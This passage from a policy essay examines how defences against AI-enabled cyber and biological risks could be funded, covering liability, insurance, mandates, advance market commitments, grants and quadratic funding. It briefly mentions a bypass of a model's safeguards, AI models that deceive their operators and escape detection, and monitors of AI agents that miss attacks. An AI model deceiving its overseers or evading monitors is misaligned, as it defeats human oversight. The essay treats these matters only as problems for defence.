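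Better safeguards would consider who is asking as well as what they ask for. Milner and Weinberger, who work for a security company, point out in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have* that the same command can be an attack or an investigation, depending on who gives it and whether they have authority over the system. They accept that a provider can't believe everyone who claims to be authorised. A provider can check a large bank's identity and ownership of its systems months in advance, but a small clinic probably won't apply until an attack has already locked its files.

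Governments can also interrupt access. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after hearing that someone had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. Any defender who relied on those models would have needed a replacement. A downloaded model is a useful backup because nobody can withdraw it, though attackers get the same benefit.

### What became of the def/acc companies?

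A defensive startup may also choose to stop making defensive technology. If its engineers can earn twice as much by building something for an AI developer or an army, its investors will question its defensive work.

Clifford's programme is a good place to look for this drift because it selected founders who wanted to build defences. When Clifford announced it, he asked for ideas about pandemics, cyberterrorism, misinformation, human control over AI, and a world with billions of AI agents. Chris_Leong warned in *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship* that the cohort might also produce autonomous weapons or medical software, which would do little to reduce the most extreme risks.

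There is too little public information to tell how many of the companies kept their original purpose. Prince and Josh, the former interns, write in *hacking away at p doom* that the cohort created companies building defensive technology. The startups at Entrepreneurs First's April 2025 demo day include makers of video advertisements, computer games and software for holiday rentals, but Entrepreneurs First doesn't say which of the startups, if any, came from def/acc.

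Three of them at least fit the theme. HelmGuard AI, which sells cybersecurity for companies that use AI, had trials under way at financial firms. Parakeet Security protects AI systems that speak with customers and had six trials. Mutable Tactics makes software that lets robots work together, "starting with defense", and won a Danish-Ukrainian competition for stopping drones. Stopping drones protects people, but software that coordinates robots could also guide an attack. These descriptions come from a page meant to attract investors, and the trials may not lead to sales. Still, the two security companies were trying to sell to businesses that bear much of their own losses, as the model would predict.

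Asymmetric Security is an example of a defensive company whose work can also contribute to general-purpose AI. Entrepreneurs First backed it, but it dates from 2025 and doesn't carry the def/acc label. It investigates fraud committed through hacked business email accounts and, according to Entrepreneurs First, charges half as much as other firms. Its job advertisement, *Founding Engineer* (2026), explains that the company also builds training scenarios and tests from real attacks, to improve its own AI and the cyber defence abilities of leading AI developers.

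That second line of work could spread good defence to far more people than Asymmetric could serve directly. It could also become the main business, and AI developers would then decide which skills are worth paying for. A model that learns to reconstruct an attack may also learn something about carrying one out. There is no sign that Asymmetric has abandoned defenders. It planned to use its new funding to hire more engineers and investigators, and later to take on ransomware and attacks by states.

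### Do buyers of attacks pay more?

States and their brokers buy software flaws to exploit, and they can pay far more than the usual reward for reporting a flaw. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for a set of flaws that would let an attacker take over an iPhone or an Android phone. In October 2025, Apple raised its top reward for reporting a comparable attack to $2 million, with bonuses that could take it above $5 million. These are advertised maximums, and brokers gain publicity from large offers, so actual payments may be much lower.

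Apple pays to have a flaw repaired, whereas a spy agency pays for secret access that lasts until somebody repairs it. If that access is worth $100,000 a month and lasts two years, the agency can pay up to $2.4 million. If defenders with AI tools find and repair the flaw after two months, the access is worth only $200,000. Making flaws cheaper to find should therefore reduce what offensive buyers will pay for flaws in software that people repair quickly, but have much less effect on what they will pay for flaws in old industrial equipment.

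Offensive buyers outbid defenders for a small number of very valuable flaws, but probably not for most defensive work. They have little use for the thousands of less valuable flaws that Project Glasswing found, and many researchers won't sell to them at any price. The more serious worry is that a state can now search for flaws itself with a capable general-purpose model instead of having to buy them one at a time, and it doesn't need the search to make a profit.

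### Reserving AI labour for defence

AI developers will soon have a great deal of AI labour, meaning the work their models can do with the available computing power. One proposal is that they pledge a fixed share of it to reducing catastrophic risks. The models could study how to keep AI under human control, design better rules for governing it, and build defences such as secure software and tools for detecting disease outbreaks.

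*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) can be used to estimate what a developer would lose from this. Its model assumes that 50% of computing power initially goes to research on more capable AI, 5% to safety research, and 45% to serving customers. Total computing power quadruples every year, but quadrupling the amount used for capability research only doubles the pace of progress. With these shares, AI in the model takes 18 months to advance from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts in every scientific field.

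If the developer doubles the safety share to 10% by taking 5 points from capability research, progress at any given stage slows by about 5% under the model's formula. The 18 months become about 18.6, a delay of less than three weeks. Raising the safety share to 20% in the same way would add about two months. If the first 5 points came instead from the share used to serve customers, research wouldn't slow, but the developer would lose a ninth of its capacity to serve them.

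So a modest reserve seems to cause little delay, at least under these assumptions. But two months matters more to a company whose rivals are only three months behind, and each developer would prefer the others to reserve resources first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition pushes both human and AI labour towards capability. It also argues that if AI advances twice as fast, each generation of models has only half as long to help with safety research before the next one replaces it. Reserving a given share for safety may therefore achieve less in a very fast race.

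OpenAI's earlier promise is a discouraging precedent. In 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything near that amount. The pledge was also weak as worded, because it would not grow with OpenAI's computing power. If computing power quadruples every year, a fifth of one year's total is only 5% of the next year's. A pledge of a fixed share of whatever computing power the developer has at the time would keep its value, provided that outsiders could check it.

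They would also have to agree on what counts as safety work. A developer could spend the whole reserve on making its models follow instructions better, which customers want anyway, and report it as safety work. One test, in the spirit of *Safetywashing*, is whether the developer would have done the work without the pledge. Repairing an open-source program that earns the developer nothing would easily pass this test.

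### Selling protection from one's own product

Developers of AI coding assistants are offering tools to find flaws that those assistants may have written, which Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* describes as a top trend in software security. A developer that sells both products can earn money from the assistant that writes a flaw and again from the tool that finds it.

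A company that sells both a coding assistant and a tool that finds flaws in code has a conflict of interest, even if nobody writes bad code on purpose. Suppose it would cost $10 million to make the assistant write safer code. A company that sells only the assistant will do this if safer code brings in more than $10 million from customers. A company that also earns $30 million from its flaw finder, and would lose half of that if its assistant made fewer mistakes, needs safer code to bring in more than $25 million. If safer code would bring in between $10 million and $25 million, only the first company will improve its assistant.

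A similar problem arises when a developer warns that its new model is dangerous and then sells access to defenders who need protection from such models. The warning may be true, but it also advertises the product. OpenAI's investments in Valthos and Red Queen Bio raise a milder version of the problem, since both companies' prospects improve if people fear what AI can do in biology.

Keeping AI developers out of defence would be a poor solution, because they know their models best and often discover a new danger first. Competition helps somewhat. If a rival's flaw finder is just as good, a developer can't count on profiting from its own assistant's mistakes, and customers may leave for a safer assistant. A hospital can buy its coding assistant from one company and its flaw finder from another. The hospital has much less choice when only a few companies can build the model that offers the best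 protection, and all of them also sell the technology it needs protection from.

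## What could make defensive technology pay?

The defence in the model's first example brought in $5 million and cost $20 million. The company could break even if its customers bore more of the harm (a higher b), if it collected more of what they saved (a higher s), or if somebody else paid $15 million of the cost (a lower C). These remedies differ mainly in who pays. Liability makes people who could have prevented the harm pay, while taxpayers or donors fund public purchases and grants.

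### Making somebody pay for the harm

Liability raises b because a company that may have to compensate others has a reason to protect them. In *d/acc*, Buterin considers four groups who could be liable for harm from AI: its users, the companies that offer it as a service, the developers who build it, and the owners of any equipment it takes over.

Buterin thinks liability for users gives the best incentives, because the user decides what the AI does. Users who might end up in court would prefer tools that follow their instructions to AI systems that act on their own. Liability for developers may lead them to keep their models closed or spy on their customers. But a user may be anonymous or have no money. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company does have money and will look for a product that is unlikely to get them sued. The average customer isn't the one who releases a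 virus, though, and Buterin accepts that companies with more resources should carry some of the liability too.

A 2024 EU directive puts liability for defective software on its makers. It requires member states to treat software, including AI, as a product by December 2026, so that a person harmed by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect. Only individuals can claim, so a company cannot recover lost business under the directive. Free open-source software is also exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

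Making owners of hijacked equipment liable for the harm it causes would probably increase sales of cyber defence the most. The small hospital in the cyber example bore 25% of a $2 million loss, and its security supplier would have broken even if the hospital had borne 37.5%. Making the hospital liable for another $250,000 of harm to outsiders would be enough. But a hospital that had just lost its records to an attacker would then also have to pay for the harm the attacker went on to do with its computers. Lawmakers could exempt owners who install updates promptly, though the rule would then work much like a mandate.

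Liability can also drive away companies that supply defensive technology. Lawsuits had pushed most American makers of whooping cough vaccine out of the market by the mid-1980s. In 1986, Congress set up a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, to compensate children injured by vaccines. A company that sells monitors for AI agents might likewise leave the market if courts held it responsible for every attack its monitor missed.

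### When the harm is too large for anyone to pay

The judgment-proof problem limits liability, because no court can collect more than a company has. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that when a smaller accident reveals an uncollectable risk, courts add that risk to the damages. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion would bear only $50 million of a $1 billion expected harm, and the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident. If the court adds $9.5 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's total expected loss rises to $1 billion, equal to the expected harm. The court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which is very hard. And a developer whose AI caused no smaller accident before the disaster would never pay the added damages.

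Governments can also make companies buy insurance before they take a risk, as most countries do with drivers. Nuclear power is the best precedent for very large accidents. American operators must buy about $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator can therefore lose money through another's carelessness. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection system, although fear of stricter regulation was probably a reason too. The law limits what operators owe, so the public would bear any losses above that limit.

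An AI version would have fewer companies to share the cost. Insurers also offer little cover; Munich Re's limit is $50 million. A government that suddenly required $10 billion of cover from each developer would have to sell the insurance itself, or the requirement would amount to a ban on the product.

### Requiring people to buy the defence

A mandate can require protection without anyone having to work out who would have borne the loss. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a grant programme at the OpenAI Foundation, gives electricity as a precedent. Early electrification brought fires and electrocutions, he writes, and insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and electrical codes gradually made it safe. "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe", he writes. The codes also require builders to install circuit breakers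 in houses they will never live in, so the protection doesn't depend on whether the person paying for it would bear the loss.

The American DNA screening rules and the Illinois audit law also create customers this way, but only among the organisations they cover. A voluntary pledge is easier to arrange than a legal requirement. Earlier in 2026, the UK government invited businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge and set aside £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized businesses. The businesses most likely to sign already take security seriously, so the money may matter more than the pledge.

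Mandates work best when the danger stays the same long enough for lawmakers to describe it. Buterin cites SB 1047 as a case where it didn't. This 2024 California bill would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model close to the best available, with a stated training cost of $6 million. Unlike a mandate for circuit breakers, which can last for decades, a mandate for a particular test of AI models may be out of date before it takes effect.

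### Promising to buy before the product exists

A company that sells to a government worries mainly that the government will push the price down once the company has paid for development. The government can reduce this worry by paying for the development in stages. Britain is trying this for AI products, including some defensive ones. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes the first contests for research contracts, which cover cyber and national security as well as health. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £60 million for the scheme, for health and care and for AI security, assurance and safe adoption. A startup that wins a contract gets income and a well-known first customer, but it may end up with a product that suits only one government department.

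In an advance market commitment, governments or donors sign a binding promise to pay a set price for any product that meets a published standard. They spend nothing if no product arrives, and companies know that the buyer can't change the price later.

The best-known example supported a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Manufacturers that joined the scheme, which opened in 2009, had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, far below the price in rich countries. The pledged money raised this to $7 for the early doses, to help pay for factories.

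The organisers wanted 200 million doses a year, and a manufacturer that promised to supply a given share of them could claim the same share of the $1.5 billion. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each could claim up to $225 million. Each company would supply 300 million doses over ten years, and the $225 million would cover an extra $3.50 a dose for the first 64 million. In total, each would receive about $1.28 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose. A company that built a factory half as large could claim only half as much of the extra money, so the design rewarded capacity as well as invention.

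Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), economists who had worked on the design, reported in *Advance Market Commitments* that three vaccines had qualified and that more than 150 million children had received one. They estimated that the vaccines had saved about 700,000 lives.

People disagree about how much of this would have happened anyway. GSK and Pfizer were both developing their vaccines for rich countries well before the scheme opened. Médecins Sans Frontières and other critics argued that donors had overpaid two large companies for products that already had a profitable market. Kremer and his co-authors reply that with a vaccine so close to completion, the scheme's purpose was to get enough factories built. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which reached poor countries at around the same time without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in those countries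 caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did.

That is fairly good evidence that the commitment sped up delivery, although it rests on one comparison and rotavirus vaccines had their own supply problems. There is much less evidence that a commitment can get a new product developed. The closest example is the third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which sold for about $2 a dose. It arrived a decade after the scheme opened, and grants also helped fund its development.

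### Which defences could a government order in advance?

An advance commitment needs a test that the seller can't pass with a useless product. Several AI defences could meet this condition.

For air cleaning, the buyer could promise a price for every lamp that removes 95% of a test germ from a standard room within a set time, without raising ozone above a safe level. For sewage monitoring, an inspector could secretly add a harmless piece of synthetic DNA to some samples and pay only the laboratories that detected it. For antibodies, the buyer could reward speed, since it can't specify an antibody against a virus that doesn't exist yet. It might hold a surprise drill each year and pay companies that designed a working antibody against an unfamiliar but harmless target within 60 days.

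Code proofs are easier still, if the buyer can write a sound specification. For example, the buyer could publish what an encryption library must do and pay whoever delivers the library with a proof that passes an automated checker.

A tool that detects when an AI is deceiving its operators doesn't meet the condition yet. Researchers can build models that lie about particular things and test the tool on those, but a tool that passes may still miss an AI that has learned to deceive in some other way. Similarly, a detector for fake videos can pass this year's test and fail against next year's generators. The buyer would have to keep changing the test, and the seller would lose the certainty that makes an advance commitment attractive.

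In November 2025, the British government announced an "advance market commitment" for AI, though it covers chips rather than defensive technology. The government would be the first customer for British AI hardware startups, spending up to £100 million (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*). Chips suit this method because buyers can measure their speed and power use.

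Prizes suit things that people can copy for free, such as a verified library, better than advance commitments do, because a prize pays once for the result rather than for each unit sold. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, produced open-source tools that nobody had to buy. But a prize pays only after the work is finished, and most entrants lose. If ten equally good teams compete for $10 million, each has an expected return of $1 million, so a project that costs $5 million isn't worth starting. The organiser therefore has to offer much more than the cost of the work or pay the teams something along the way.

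In the October package, Britain announced a £15 million AI Challenge Prize for solving people's common problems. HM Treasury says the first award will be for health, so the prize may not fund defensive technology for some time.

### Paying part of the cost

Grants lower C directly, and they can pay for work too uncertain to order in advance. The largest potential donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, though it has so far promised much more money than it has granted. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*, reports that the foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025.

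| When | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion promised | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion expected over the next year | All programmes |
| Later in 2026 | More than $130 million in grants nearly ready | AI resilience |
| December 2026 | $1 billion approved in eight months, several hundred million dollars paid | All programmes |

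The $25 billion promise came without a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The March figure comes from the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, who wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to cover jobs and community programmes as well as disease and resilience. The December figures come from *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, by the Chinese trade outlet 钛媒体.

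The OpenAI Foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and has now approved $1 billion, about 0.6% of its assets. American law requires most private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. It also can't spend its shares until it sells them or borrows against them.

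The AI resilience programme is broader than defensive technology. It covers biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and research on how AI affects young people. Zaremba's plans for biological and cyber defence fit the model well. In biological defence, he wants to fund protection that works against any pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. In cyber defence, he wants to help organisations that can't afford to protect themselves, since large companies can already spend heavily. A grant to a bank, for example, would mostly replace money the bank would have spent anyway.

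Outsiders can't easily tell how closely the grants follow this plan. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation still listed Zaremba's essay as the resilience programme's latest news. Two weeks earlier, its science staff had published details of their own spending in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), which announced more than $125 million for open research data and described some of the projects. It justified the funding on the grounds that no single institution has enough reason to pay for such data, and the same argument applies to outbreak warnings. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names all 163 local nonprofits that shared another $50 million, so the Foundation does sometimes publish full lists of recipients.

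OpenAI, separately from its Foundation, also promised $1 billion in September 2026 for organisations that protect essential services, beginning in the United States with water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes this as subsidised access to OpenAI's tools, training and technical support. A water company can use these tools to find flaws in its software, but will still need its own money to replace an old control system.

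Cash grants are hard to replace for alignment research with no foreseeable customer. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI's contribution brought it to more than £27 million. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million, and some also get computing power. The institute chooses the projects through its existing process, which makes it easier to accept money from a company whose products the research may criticise.

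### Britain's October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced about £600 million of AI spending, most of it for security. HM Treasury's figures for the defensive part are below.

| Programme | Government money | Company contributions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Up to £200 million in credits and support |
| Biological surveillance and countermeasures | £65 million | |
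| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | |
| Total | £415 million | Up to £200 million |

The biosecurity lab will be an independent nonprofit that uses AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A public laboratory can produce outbreak warnings without having to find customers for them. According to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

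Adding the £200 million to the £100 million would exaggerate the lab's budget, because the lab can't use credits to pay a biologist or run a clinical trial. If it would otherwise have bought £50 million of AI services, the credits free only £50 million for other things, and the remaining credits are worth whatever the extra computing achieves. The companies also set the price of their own credits, which probably cost them less to supply.

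The lab will also rely on companies whose models add to the danger it studies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Clifford, previously the prime minister's AI adviser, welcoming the lab on behalf of Anthropic. The lab has good reason to want the best models, but it would be safer with enough money to switch suppliers.

The new vulnerability centre will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to improve the country's defences, with £25 million going to British companies through a challenge fund. Computer Weekly reported that the earlier vision for the Shield was technology that finds and repairs software flaws at machine speed. The repairs matter most, because Project Glasswing left thousands of reported flaws unfixed and a centre that only found more would add to the backlog. The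 government also plans to explore a regulatory sandbox, where companies could try out security agents under relaxed or special rules, including on critical infrastructure. That could help with installation, the stage where many defences fail.

The package is large for a public programme but small compared with the industry's spending. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* notes that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion of operating expenses in the previous year, about 15 times the package.

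### Funding things that will never have a buyer

Some defences have no natural customer at any price, so donors have to decide which of thousands of projects deserve money. Buterin, who has spent years on this question, accepts two common criticisms of funding public goods: that governments have used it to justify heavy-handed central planning, and that the money tends to go to insiders or to whatever sounds good. He wants methods that spread the decision among many people.

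In quadratic funding, members of the public donate to projects, and a central fund adds more according to how many people gave. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project should receive

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

The fund pays the difference between this total and the donations. If it can't afford every payment, it reduces them all by the same proportion. Here are three invented projects that each raise $100, with a fund of $5,100.

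| Project | Donations | Total by the formula | Full payment from the fund | Payment the fund can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app that warns of scams | 100 people give $1 each | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,950 |
| Obscure code library inside thousands of programs | 4 experts give $25 each | $400 | $300 | $150 |
| Tool that only one company wants | 1 company gives $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The square roots counter free riding, which left the wall around Varian's city too low. With 100 equal donors and a large enough fund, an extra dollar from one citizen raises the wall's budget by about $100, so he will give it as long as each dollar spent on the wall is worth at least one cent to him. When it is worth just one cent to each of the 100 citizens, it is worth one dollar to the city as a whole, so the city should stop spending more.

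The table also shows that quadratic funding easily becomes a popularity contest, as Buterin concedes, and projects have to put a lot of effort into campaigning. Apps that people see every day do well, while the software library underneath them gets almost nothing, even if a flaw in the library would do far more damage. The organisers also have to check identities, because one person who splits $100 among 100 false names earns the same payment as 100 real supporters giving $1 each.

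Retroactive funding pays for projects after they have proved useful, because it is easier to judge what has helped than to predict what will. Optimism, a blockchain project, has a group of selected experts choose the winners. Buterin thinks this reduces the influence of popularity but increases that of personal ties. Builders also need money to live on until they are paid. A widely used software library can prove useful within a few years, but a defence against a pandemic may be worth building even if it sits unused for decades.

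Deep funding, Buterin's latest proposal, tries to get money to obscure software libraries. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them, which suggests that people are bad at valuing things on a large scale. Jurors in deep funding therefore compare two projects and judge which contributed more to a third, and by how much, rather than estimating what a project is worth to humanity. Suppose they decide that an encryption program deserves 30% of the credit for a secure messaging app, and that a small library deserves half the credit for the encryption program. The library then receives 15% of any money for the app, or $15,000 out of $100,000, even if the donors have never heard of it.

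There are far too many such pairs for people to judge, so anyone can enter an AI model that estimates all of them. The organisers then combine the models in the way that best matches a random sample of the jurors' answers. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, though a model could match the sample well and still be wrong elsewhere, perhaps because its creator intended it. The method works best for software, where one program plainly relies on another. It is less clear what network of projects could be used to direct money to a sewage laboratory.

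All three methods still need somebody to put money into the fund. They improve the choice of projects, but each person still has a reason to let others pay.

### Would intervention do more harm than good?

Officials may fund the wrong projects. The usual American example is Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee. But the same energy department office lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it early. A funder that backs risky projects should expect some to fail, and should be judged on all of them together. The bigger danger with defensive technology is that a successful project helps attackers. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity researcher Moulange recommends asking how long a rival state or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning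 about it. These questions come from Jason Matheny, who runs RAND and used to direct research for American intelligence agencies.

Officials can also make their own ignorance less damaging by paying for results. An advance commitment to pay for a result requires them to know what they want, but not which company can make it. Liability requires them to know even less, since each company decides how to reduce its own risk.

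Another objection is that public money displaces private money. Studies of American research grants to small companies have reached opposite conclusions. Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that companies cut their own research spending by about as much as they received. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared energy companies that narrowly won a grant with companies that narrowly missed one. A small early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, mainly because it paid for a prototype. Howell's comparison is more convincing because the two groups were so similar. Her result suggests giving small grants to young companies that have nothing to show investors yet.

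Free credits can displace private money in a different way. If OpenAI subsidises its own security tools for water companies, an independent startup may lose those customers even if its product is better. A voucher that water companies could spend with any approved supplier would avoid this, though OpenAI would have less reason to pay for it.

Moulange's own objection is that paying for a tool doesn't get anybody to use it. He complains that research papers promise to accelerate vaccine development when nobody has asked vaccine developers whether they need the tool, whether it beats what they have, or whether they can get it running in less than a month. "The tool isn't the defence", he writes. A business quickly finds out if nobody wants its tool, because customers don't pay for it, but governments and academic funders may never find this out about the tools they fund.

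Moulange thinks defensive projects should look for paying customers where they can. Where they can't find any, he suggests that funders check in advance that the intended users want the tool, and give them early versions so that they learn to use it and can ask for changes. Funders can also run randomized trials of how much the tool helps. Researchers have run such trials to see whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, and Moulange would like the same for expert defenders. Public laboratories could run these trials fairly easily. For example, Britain's biosecurity lab could give a new detection tool to half of the country's regional health teams and compare how quickly each half noticed a simulated outbreak.

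A paying customer doesn't guarantee that the most valuable defence reaches people, either. Moulange mentions that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely set it aside in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology and had a better market.

### Matching the remedy to the defence

A remedy helps most when it changes the term that is holding a defence back.

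| Defence | What holds it back | Most promising remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for banks and large companies | Little, except harm to outsiders (b) | Liability for losses they pass on to others | Companies pay lawyers instead of fixing flaws |
| Security for hospitals and utilities | High cost of fitting it (C), low b | Grants or vouchers for installation, then a duty to install updates | Money goes on finding flaws that nobody repairs |
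| Open-source software | No buyer | Grants for maintainers, deep funding, prizes for verified code | Popular projects get the money |
| Indoor air cleaning | Weak evidence of benefit, landlords' low b | Public trials, then building standards | Standards fix a poor design in place |
| DNA screening | b close to zero | A mandate for every supplier | Orders move to suppliers outside the rules |
| Vaccines and antibodies | Government bargaining power (s) | Early grants, then an advance market commitment | A later government withdraws the money |
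| Outbreak warning | No buyer | A public laboratory with a steady budget | Cuts in quiet years |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Harm to outsiders (b) | Liability for companies that deploy agents, with compulsory insurance | Insurers exclude the worst losses |
| Alignment research and detection of deceptive AI | No buyer and no reliable test | Grants from funders independent of AI developers | The work mainly makes AI more capable |
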